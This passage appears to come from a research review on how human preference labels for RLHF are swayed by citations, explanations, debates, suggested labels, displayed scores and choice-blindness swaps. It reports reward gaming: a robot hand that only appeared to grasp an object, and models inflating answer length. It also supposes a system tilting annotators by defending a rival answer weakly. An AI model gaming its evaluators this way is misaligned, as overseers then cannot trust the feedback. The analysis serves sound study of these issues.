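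In their reanalysis of SciArena, Hou and colleagues separated the effect of the number of citations from the effect of their diversity. They measured diversity by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, while an answer with eight citations, five to one paper and one each to three others, scores 1.55. One standard deviation more diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points at a fixed number of citations, while one standard deviation more citations lowered it by 3.5 points at fixed diversity.

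The second comparison is between answers that spread their citations equally widely, so the additional citations often repeat papers already cited. Researchers may find this repetition distracting, or take it as a sign that an answer relies on a few papers.

The figures below convert these results to the common scale, approximately in the case of Hou and colleagues:

| Votes | Feature | Log-odds shift per standard deviation |
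|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | Number of citations | 0.21 |
| Search Arena | Supporting citations | 0.29 |
| Search Arena | Irrelevant citations | 0.27 |
| SciArena, Zhao and colleagues | Number of citations | 0.04 |
| SciArena, Zhao and colleagues | Supporting citations | 0.16 |
| SciArena, Zhao and colleagues | Irrelevant or contradicting citations | −0.15 |
| SciArena, Hou and colleagues | Number of citations | −0.14 |
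| SciArena, Hou and colleagues | Diversity of citations | 0.07 |
| ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues | Number of citations | −0.26 |
| ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues | Diversity of citations | 0.47 |

Expertise can't explain why the number of citations has a coefficient of 0.04 in one analysis of SciArena and −0.14 in the other, since the votes come from the same arena. As with length, statistical controls probably explain much of the gap, because answers with more citations also tend to cite more papers (diversity) and contain more unique content, both of which voters like. The overlap Hou and colleagues report between their features limits any correlation to about 0.7. At that limit, leaving out diversity would raise the coefficient from −0.14 to only about −0.09, and leaving out unique content as well would raise it to about zero. The rest of the gap may come from which votes were analyzed.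 Hou and colleagues dropped ties and answers without citations, and if uncited answers usually lose, keeping them would raise the coefficient.

Expertise is a more plausible explanation for the gap between SciArena and Search Arena, but access to the sources may matter too. Annotators in SciArena and ResearchQA could consult the cited papers, and a trained researcher who votes as part of a project has more reason to check them than someone who asked a search model a quick question. The researchers may also have recognised many of the papers. An arena could separate the effect of knowledge from that of checking by showing the same experts some answers with working links and others without.

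The ResearchQA annotators were also less likely to prefer responses with citation mismatches, such as a citation number with no entry in the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered a response's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. Annotators can spot this error without opening any source, so the result shows that they paid attention to the references but not that they read the sources.

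All of these results are correlations, but Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on model judges. Earlier researchers had added fake references to answers, whereas this team damaged the real reference list of one answer in each pair and left the text alone. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the years lowered the models' preference for the damaged answer by 6 to 20 points. Wrong but plausible past years lowered the preference more than impossible future years did. Attaching the wrong web address to each title lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, although a reader who followed the links would have found the wrong papers. The judges couldn't open links, so they could respond only to how the list looked.

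### Explanations of one answer

Unlike a citation, a rationale contains the argument itself. It may defend or criticise one answer, argue for both sides, or simply suggest a verdict. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiment, notes on a task improved preference labels, but those notes didn't favour either answer.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how explanations affect people's judgments of factual claims. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, which were meant to fool readers. Each worker saw one of five displays. The explanations came from ChatGPT, which reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

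| Shown with the claim | Workers' accuracy where the explanation was right | Workers' accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, explanations raised workers' accuracy from 59% to 74%. The passages raised it to 73%, but workers took two and a half minutes per claim with them, compared with one minute with explanations.

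Correct explanations moved workers 1.45 towards the verdict on the log-odds scale, and wrong ones moved them 0.58. The average, about 1.0, can be read as the effect of any explanation, with correctness adding or subtracting about 0.4. Workers therefore detected some bad explanations but followed most of them. When they resisted, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted its own verdict.

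These estimates are rough, because only 16 workers saw each display. The fall from 49% to 35% is about 1.7 standard errors, and the pull of 1.0 has a standard error of nearly 0.25. The claims that ChatGPT got wrong may have been harder, but the comparison with workers who saw no explanation largely controls for that.

The value of explanations depends on how often they are right. At the accuracies in the table, explanations are better than no help if more than 35% of them are right, and better than the passages if more than 70% are. This should worry developers who let a model defend its own answers, because they most need humans to disagree when the model is wrong.

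Workers who saw any kind of evidence were fairly confident even when they were wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who saw only the passages were more confident than those who saw only an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are especially good at creating false confidence.

### Critiques

A critique can have the opposite effect by helping an annotator notice an answer's flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this in the OpenAI paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries that answered a question about a passage. Labellers listed every flaw they could find and rated the summary from 1 to 7. Some also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click.

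On summaries by the same model that wrote the critiques, unassisted labellers found a flaw 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6. Assisted labellers found one 78% of the time and gave an average of 4.9.

To test whether the lower ratings were more accurate, Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them, so the critiques supplied real information. The writers of the flawed summaries considered 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers'. But assisted labellers listed more critiques, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Part of the lower rating may therefore reflect complaints that labellers should have rejected, and they rewrote only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

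Saunders and colleagues also tried critiques on pairwise comparisons, the task closest to preference labelling. They treated the majority view of five unassisted labellers as correct and checked whether critiques brought a single labeller closer to it. Critiques written by people clearly did. Critiques written by the model gave only small gains that could have been due to chance, though labellers worked faster. The team dropped this approach because detecting an effect took too much labelling.

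The weak result has at least two possible explanations besides weak critiques. If a critique revealed a flaw that all five unassisted labellers had missed, the assisted labeller would count as wrong for noticing it. And if critiques make both answers look worse by the same amount, the loss cancels in r_A − r_B, though it wouldn't if only one answer had a critique. A system that could attach critiques only to a competing system's answers might gain an advantage even when every critique was valid.

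### One side or both

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared one-sided arguments with debates. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they couldn't read. In a debate, two copies of a model that had read the story each defended one answer for three rounds. In a consultancy, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. The interface marked quotations that appeared in the story.

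The researchers trained 30 people as judges, and the 21 they kept for the test made 953 judgements. Judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. They could also tell fairly well when to trust their own judgement. In one version of the debate, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those judgements were right.

The 78% accuracy shows that one-sided arguments can inform people, even though half the consultants argued for the wrong answer. But the judges started without access to the story, and the verified quotations gave them facts they could rely on. Khan and colleagues warn that without these quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Removing the quotations lowered accuracy in a test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

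*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged statements on ten little-known technical subjects, such as mirror life, without being given verified quotations. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

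The gain from debate is less certain than the percentages suggest. They fit a group of about 92 people, and at that size 57.6% is only one and a half standard errors above chance. The group also started below 50%, so if many of the first answers were guesses, guessing again would have raised the score. Another group provides better evidence. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after members read the same kind of debate and before they discussed it with others, although this gain isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When Carro and colleagues combined the two groups, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which is clearly above chance.

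The consultancy result is easy to misread as a sign that one-sided arguments had no effect. Let p_R be the share of people who choose the true statement when the consultant defends it, and p_W the share who choose it when the consultant attacks it. If consultants defend each statement equally often, then

accuracy = (p_R + p_W) / 2

pull = p_R − p_W

If people ignore the consultant, their accuracy might be 49% both when the consultant is right (p_R) and when the consultant is wrong (p_W). If nearly everyone follows the consultant, p_R might be 98% and p_W 0%. The average is 49% either way. This average can show whether an argument carried information, but not how strongly it moved people. To show that, researchers need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants.

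In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation shifted average belief substantially. Arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive, though it produced more of the very large changes in belief.

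People who heard the case for the conspiracy theory also rated the model as more informative and collaborative than people who heard the case against it did. These ratings are closer to a preference label than a change in belief is, so if annotators scored such conversations for helpfulness, the misleading ones could get higher scores. But each person had only one kind of conversation, and might have rated it differently if they could have compared it with the other kind.

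Hearing the opposing case seems to help most when the first argument was wrong. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a later correction reversed the effect of the arguments for a conspiracy theory. In the fact-checking experiment, showing arguments for both verdicts raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. On those figures, showing both sides is better only if the single explanation is right less than 60% of the time. An annotator who sees a good argument and a skilful bad one may not know which to believe.

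### Suggested labels

A suggested label can influence annotators even without an argument for it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions of vaccines in New York. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw themes proposed by a language model, either as text or already highlighted among the options.

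Annotators adopted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They weren't faster, but with most kinds of suggestion they were more confident and felt they understood the task better. Their failure rate on questions that tested basic understanding didn't change significantly, although these questions were easy and might not have detected a small improvement.

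Experts also follow suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelled transcripts by topic. Their agreement with a language model, measured by Cohen's kappa to correct for chance matches, was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw the model's suggestions. The paper attributes the rise to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The suggestions may also have pointed out topics that the experts had overlooked. Agreement would rise in either case, so this measure can't show how much of the change was an improvement.

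Annotators don't accept every suggested label. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the wrong labels that a model suggested for social media posts, and the researchers concluded that the students weren't very susceptible to the model's errors. The wrong suggestions may have been easy to spot, since some labelled unrelated posts as comments on the topic. Schroeder and colleagues chose a task where several labels could be reasonable, which makes a suggestion harder to reject.

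Suggestions can also make a model look better than it is. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose significantly. Similarly, if a developer showed annotators a model's own verdict on two responses and then trained on their choices, the labels treated as human preferences would partly reflect that verdict.

### From judging truth to choosing a response

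Of these experiments on rationales and suggestions, only the one Saunders et al. abandoned asked people to compare two responses for quality. Si et al., Khan et al. and Carro et al. measured judgements of truth, Costello et al. measured belief, and the studies of suggested labels had people categorise a single text.

The results on truth should carry over best to comparisons that depend on a fact the annotator can't easily check. Someone comparing two answers about an unfamiliar drug is in much the same position as a worker judging an obscure claim about Neptune. The debate experiments also resemble pairwise comparisons in form, since judges choose between two answers after reading an argument for each. An ordinary response with a defence attached is like a consultancy, except that the annotator usually can't ask the defender questions.

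The fact-checking experiment is a worse match for preference labeling when one response is clearer or more useful. An annotator can see that directly, so a rationale may have less influence than it would on a hidden fact. But if the two responses are nearly equal, or the choice is a matter of taste, the annotator has little basis for resisting a suggestion. The experiment's pull of 1.0 could therefore be too high for some preference labels and too low for others.

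Researchers could directly measure how strongly a rationale pulls annotators toward the response it supports by showing the same pair to two groups, one with a rationale for A and the other with a rationale for B. If the two rationales are equally persuasive, the pull is half the difference between the groups' log-odds of choosing A, just as the position effect in Copilot Arena was half the difference between the top and bottom slots. Adding a group that sees no rationale and a group that sees both would show whether the opposing rationale cancels the effect. If experts also identified the better response in each pair, researchers could compare the pull of rationales for the better response with that of rationales for the worse one.

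Showing both sides protects annotators only if someone argues the other side well. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges most often reached wrong verdicts because the model defending the right answer argued weakly. In the fact-checking experiment, workers who saw two-sided explanations most often relied on which argument seemed stronger, and ChatGPT sometimes conceded the point it was supposed to dispute. A system that wrote both rationales could tilt the choice toward its own answer by defending its rival's badly, and the display would still look balanced to the annotator.

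## Interfaces altered on purpose: displayed scores, reworded questions and swapped answers

Some researchers have changed the annotation interface to see how far they could steer people's answers. In one driving game, people were much more likely to choose the higher-scoring of two routes when they could see the scores, a shift of about 1.2 on the log-odds scale. Rewording the question shifted their choices by about 0.4 on the same scale. In another experiment, people chose between two chatbot answers and were then asked to explain why they had picked the one they had rejected. In 91% of cases, they did not object. This suggests that annotators may not correct a wrongly recorded choice, although the experiment did not change what anyone chose.

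### Two ways to judge a route

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran the game experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* and added more in a 2026 revision. An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume a formula for how they choose, and it infers their preferences incorrectly if they choose differently. The team tried to get people to choose as the formula assumes, instead of looking for a formula that fits people better, as researchers usually do.

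Players drive a van across a grid of roads. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks take one away. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns 50 points, or hits a sheep, which loses 50. Participants learned the rules by playing and then compared pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long.

The partial return of a route is the number of points the van collects along it. Its regret is how far the route lowers the best final score the player could have reached. If V* is the most points a player can still earn from a given position, then

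regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

A perfect route has a regret of zero. Either quantity can replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen) = σ(partial return of A − partial return of B)

P(A chosen) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

The paper illustrates the difference with a map where each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the destination earns 50. Partial return and regret favour different routes. For example, suppose the van starts five moves from the destination, so its best possible score is 45. On Route A, it drives three moves directly away from the destination and picks up a coin on the last one. On Route B, it drives three moves towards the destination.

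| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The partial return formula gives Route A a 73% chance of being chosen, and the regret formula gives it less than 1%. Most people would presumably pick Route B. An earlier paper by much the same group, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), found that regret described people's choices better than partial return did. It also suggested using the interface to nudge people to choose in line with whichever formula an algorithm assumes. Many algorithms still assume partial return, partly because it is simpler to learn with.

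### Showing the score

In the first experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each compared 35 to 50 pairs of routes and said which showed better behaviour. One group of 39 saw each route's partial return, labelled as its score. Another group of 43 saw each route's regret, labelled as "opportunity cost", and the two figures used to calculate it. Neither group was told to use the numbers. A control group of 42 saw only the routes.

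Without any numbers, workers' choices agreed with partial return 48.6% of the time. With the score on screen, agreement rose to 75.3%. Displaying the opportunity cost raised agreement with regret from 55.9% to 75.8%. These log-odds shifts of 1.2 and 0.9 are similar to the shift of about 1.0 that explanations produced in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. (They are approximate, partly because the data can include ties.)

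The researchers calculated both displays accurately from the same game rules. The two groups gave different labels because each saw a different true fact about the routes. Each group's choices best fitted the formula behind its own display. If the numbers had simply helped people understand the rules, either display should have brought choices closer to both formulas.

The researchers taught everyone the game's scoring rules, which were the true reward, and kept those rules the same throughout. They wanted to change how people turned the rules into choices, without changing what people valued, so that an algorithm could learn the rules more accurately. They never displayed a false score, so the experiment shows that people will use a number they have good reason to trust, but not how often they would follow a misleading one.

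### Training people and rewording the question

A developer who already knew the true score would not need to ask people for their preferences, so the team tested two methods that don't require knowing that score.

In one experiment, ten people learned to calculate a route's partial return, practised choosing by it with feedback, and were told not to favour a van that looked likely to score more later. Another ten learned to choose by the best possible final score, which gives the same answer as choosing by regret when both routes start in the same place. A control group of ten learned only the game. Each person then compared 50 pairs of routes on a new map without feedback.

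In a follow-up, the researchers taught new groups the same rules in the delivery game, but had them compare routes in another game with different points, in which a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroid fields and gold nuggets.

The other method changed only the question put to each group of nine people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers expected to favour partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which they expected to favour regret.

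| Change to the interface or training | Target formula | Agreement in the control group | Agreement after the change | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | 1.2 |
| Opportunity cost displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | 0.9 |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | 1.0 |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | 0.3 |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | 1.4 |
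| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | 0.0 |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | 0.4 |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | −0.1 |

Training worked for both formulas in the original game, but only the partial return training carried over to the new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game were tired. These people found it harder to focus than the partial return group, but their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant very difficult. Another likely reason, which the researchers also mention, is that training had little room to raise agreement. People without the training already agreed with regret 73% of the time in the new game, and even in the original game training raised agreement only to about 75%.

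People trained to follow a rule did not necessarily believe in it. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that the route with the higher score so far was better, the partial return group averaged 4.2 out of 7, while the regret group averaged 6.3 for its own rule. Annotators who follow written guidelines may likewise produce consistent labels that differ from their own preferences. Developers often want this, but "human preference" is then a loose description of the labels.

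The effect of training is hard to separate from the effect of the question, because the trained groups also answered a new question. The partial return group, for example, had to say which path had "the highest score so far". Its members had just learned what that phrase meant, so they were following an instruction more than expressing a preference.

The result for rewording alone is less certain than the table suggests. It is statistically significant for partial return, but the test treats each choice as independent, even though the choices came from nine people per group. If two of the nine had chosen purely by partial return while the rest ignored the new wording, agreement would have risen by about the 10 points observed.

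The team also excluded many people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. In the question experiment, it removed 33 of 60 people. In the training experiment, it removed 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but such uneven exclusions may undo that. In the displayed scores experiment, the researchers lost the excluded data and don't know how many people they removed.

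A further test shows that the effect of a question can be hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to focus attention on where the van ended up. This did not clearly bring choices closer to the formula the researchers had in mind, but it did bring them significantly closer to regret, which evaluates the decision to enter a tunnel rather than the luck that followed. The question about better decision-making was meant to favour regret, but agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% under that wording, a drop that could be due to chance.

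### What the algorithm learned

Changing the labels was meant to help an algorithm recover the game's scoring rules. To test whether it did, the researchers divided each set of labels into smaller training sets, learned a reward function from each, and worked out how a van would drive if it maximized that function. They scored the driving by the true rules, on a scale where random moves get 0 and perfect play gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

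In most cases, the changed labels led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels did. This held for both displays, although with partial return the control labels did equally well when the training sets were largest. It also held for both reworded questions in the original game, and for both kinds of training when people labelled the new game.

Some of these gains are puzzling because the algorithm learned more from labels that did not fit the regret formula any better. This happened with the regret training in the new game and with the question about decision-making in the original game. The labels may have improved in a way that the agreement figures don't capture, or the gains may be partly luck. The researchers judged the gains by comparing curves, and all the training sets in each condition came from the same nine or ten people.

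The one clear failure was with people trained on partial return in the original game. They followed the formula well, but the algorithm learned poorly from their choices when it assumed they were using that formula. The researchers traced this at least partly to the routes they had asked people to compare.

Suppose the algorithm wrongly adds 2 points to every move, so an ordinary move earns 1 point instead of losing 1. If two routes have three moves each, both gain 6 points and the difference between them stays the same, so the wrong rules predict people's choices just as well as the right ones. But a van that follows the wrong rules will drive around forever, because it earns a point for every move. Only a pair in which one route ends early can reveal the mistake, because that route collects fewer of the extra points.

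Few of the 500 pairs were of this kind. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one route reached the destination early, with labels calculated from the true rules, the algorithm learned near-optimal driving more often. Choices that fit the assumed formula are therefore not enough if the pairs leave out information the algorithm needs. An ordinary reward model for chat doesn't have this particular problem because it gives each complete response a single score, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

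### From routes to written answers

Partial return and regret differ only when something can still happen after the part people judge. If two routes start at the same place and both run to the end of the game, V*(end) is zero for both. The starting value cancels too, which leaves

regret of B − regret of A = partial return of A − partial return of B

In ordinary chat training, both responses answer the same prompt and developers usually treat each one as complete. The two formulas then predict the same choices, so steering annotators from one formula to the other would have no effect.

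The difference could reappear in longer conversations. For example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately useful but may lead to a much better answer later. Annotators might rate it lower when asked about "immediate outcomes" than when asked about "better decision-making." This is plausible, but nobody in these experiments judged such a conversation.

The game also had an exact score that everyone had learned to maximize. A number displayed beside a chatbot's answer would normally be a person's or another model's estimate of its quality. Annotators would have less reason to trust that estimate, but they might also find it harder to check. We therefore can't assume that the shift would be the same size for text as it was in the game.

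The reworded questions also differ in meaning, so a person who answers them differently is not being inconsistent. The problem arises when a developer treats the answers as interchangeable. Annotators can also interpret the same wording differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Showing each of them the same pair again would not reveal this, because each could apply their own interpretation consistently.

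Some newer work on interfaces does include text. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people give repeated feedback through six kinds of interface, on tasks that involved summarizing text and adjusting image colours. They argue that measuring preferences is an interface design problem before it is a modelling problem, including in RLHF.

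### A score that labellers overruled

People don't always follow a displayed score. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to help train a simulated robot arm to open a window. The volunteers watched two short animations side by side and pressed an arrow key to choose the better one, with a limit of 400 comparisons in total. Above each animation, the researchers displayed the total reward the arm had earned under the task's true scoring rules, as a "soft reference" for pairs that were hard to judge.

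In one kind of comparison, most of the volunteers preferred the animation with the lower score. The researchers explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a viewer.

This doesn't contradict the result from the driving game. Cao and colleagues don't report how often volunteers went against the score, and they had no group that labelled without it. The volunteers could have rejected the score in a few striking cases and followed it in most others. They might also have chosen the clumsy movement even less often without the score.

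Differences between the tasks could have affected how much people relied on the displayed number. In the driving game, only the score mattered, and working out the better route took some calculation. Someone watching a robot arm can see whether it moves awkwardly and may care about that regardless of the score. A displayed number, like a rationale, probably influences labels most when a pair is hard to judge.

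The robot study encouraged volunteers to use the score in just those cases. It asked them to avoid ties, and the paper describes the score as helpful when they didn't know which animation was better. If they used it that way, some of the labels treated as human feedback were copies of the true reward. This would make the labels more accurate in the simulation, but also make the feedback look more informative than people's unaided judgement.

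### Asking people to defend the answer they rejected

The other kind of deliberate alteration comes after the choice. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced the option one chose with the one rejected. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, which summarizes the experiment, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment.

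Wu (2026) adapted this method to chatbot answers in *Aligning to Illusions*. (A different Wu wrote *Style Over Substance* with Aji.) Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels. They read the context, saw both answers side by side in random positions, and chose the better one.

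After half of these choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for written reasons. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other answer, so participants could spot the swap only from memory.

Across the 200 swaps, participants wrote that something was wrong only 18 times, or 9%. Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by which answer they seemed to describe, and then checked the results by hand:

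| What the written reason contained | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the answer the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the answer now on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The clearest invented reasons are the 42 that describe the substituted answer. One pair of answers concerned why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose the answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed a different answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing its claim about brightness.

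The 69 reasons that fit the original choice are harder to interpret. One participant praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, although that detail appeared only in the answer they had originally chosen. They may have noticed the swap and said nothing, or written from memory without reading the new page. The vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", could come from people who were barely paying attention. The 91% figure is therefore the share of swaps that drew no explicit objection, and in most of those swaps the participant did not clearly defend the wrong answer.

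### How much people really noticed

Twenty of the 50 participants (40%) showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected to at least one, and the other nine never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Even the participants who described the swaps in the questionnaire had not objected to most of their own.

People may not report a swapped answer because they assume they misclicked, don't want to cause trouble, or want to finish the task. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils during choice blindness experiments to look for swaps that people detected but didn't report. Pupils widened on manipulated trials whether or not people reported a swap. The researchers conclude that people in these experiments mostly notice the swap but hesitate to report it.

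Wu replies that it makes no difference to a company collecting labels whether annotators notice the swap and say nothing or have forgotten their choice, because the record is wrong either way. That is true, but the difference matters for fixing the problem. A button marked "this is not the answer I chose" might recover many of the errors if annotators notice the swap, but it would help much less if they have forgotten what they chose.

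Participants may also have cared little about which answer won. Their choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of the paired answers may also have been very similar, since Wu required them to differ by only a little over a tenth on a measure of how many characters must change to turn one into the other. People would probably object more often if a page showed them as having chosen an answer they thought was dangerous or plainly false. In earlier experiments, people detected a third to a half of the swaps when the choices concerned their moral views.

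### What a written reason can and cannot catch

Wu's experiment shows that asking people to explain a choice may not reveal that the record of it is wrong. It did not test whether an interface can change a first choice, because participants chose under ordinary conditions, with the answers in random positions, before the page changed. It therefore produced no log-odds shift to compare with the effects of position, length or displayed scores.

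Wrong records occur in practice. Wu's example is UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Wu also reversed labels on purpose to see how this would degrade reward models trained on them.

Companies that collect written reasons, as NVIDIA did, can still use them to catch some wrongly recorded choices. In Wu's data, 9% of the reasons said the answer was wrong and another 34.5% described the answer the participant had actually chosen. A reviewer who compared each reason with both answers could have found signs of error in 87 of the 200 swaps. The other 113 reasons would not have helped, and 42 of them would have supported the false record. This check would also raise some false alarms, because a genuine reason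 can fit both answers, and Wu doesn't report how often that happened.

The figures could differ on a real annotation platform. Many platforms keep both answers on screen throughout, which would make a swap easier to spot. But many also don't ask for reasons, so annotators would spend less time looking at the recorded choice.

A false record might also influence later choices. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier experiments in which, immediately after a swap, people liked the swapped-in option more. Wu cites similar results for political attitudes, where a swap changed how people intended to vote. An annotator who defends a long answer they had rejected might become more favourable to long answers in the next few pairs. Wu did not test this, but could have compared participants' choices just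 after a swap with their choices after a page with no swap.

Wu also tried the swap on 15 language models acting as judges. After a model chose an answer and explained why, Wu thanked it in the next message for preferring the other answer. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their original choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. When Wu first asked for a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every swap.

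Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly named the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested properly in this condition, the median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. A developer who lets any party to the comparison comment on a model judge's verdict could therefore record that party's opinion instead of the judge's.

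## Models trained to win human comparisons

A model trained to win human comparisons can learn to exploit how people judge its work, even if nobody intended this. Length is the best-documented case. In one set of experiments, longer answers accounted for about half to nearly all of the improvement in reward. There is also evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but the main experiment had serious flaws, and the content of those answers seems to have persuaded people at least as much as their presentation did.

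### A robot hand in front of a camera

In an early example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot and asked which showed better behaviour. They fitted a reward model to the choices and used it to train the robot. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach it to do backflips.

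OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was trained on human comparisons to grasp an object. It instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People rewarded this because they couldn't judge depth from the video. The researchers kept the task the same and fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

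Collecting more comparisons would probably not have helped with the robot hand, because a person watching from the same angle would have made the same mistake. More comparisons do help when people can see what is going wrong. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Fresh comparisons correct this because a person can see that the rallies are pointless.

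Language models soon showed similar behaviour. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers preferred summaries that copied sentences straight from the source, so the models learned to copy. This preference concerned content, and the labellers had a reason for it, because OpenAI had asked them only to ensure accuracy. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. OpenAI notes that the right length depends on what a summary is for, so it is harder to say whether those labellers were mistaken.

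### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from training came from response length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preference labels: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on a technical question site (Stack), and automatically generated labels for conversations (RLCD).

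The study grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward within each range. If a trained model scores higher only because it writes more, its answers should score no better than the original model's answers of the same length. Dividing the average improvement within ranges by the total improvement gives the share of the gain that length does not explain.

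| Labels | How often the longer answer won in the data | Average length before and after training, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

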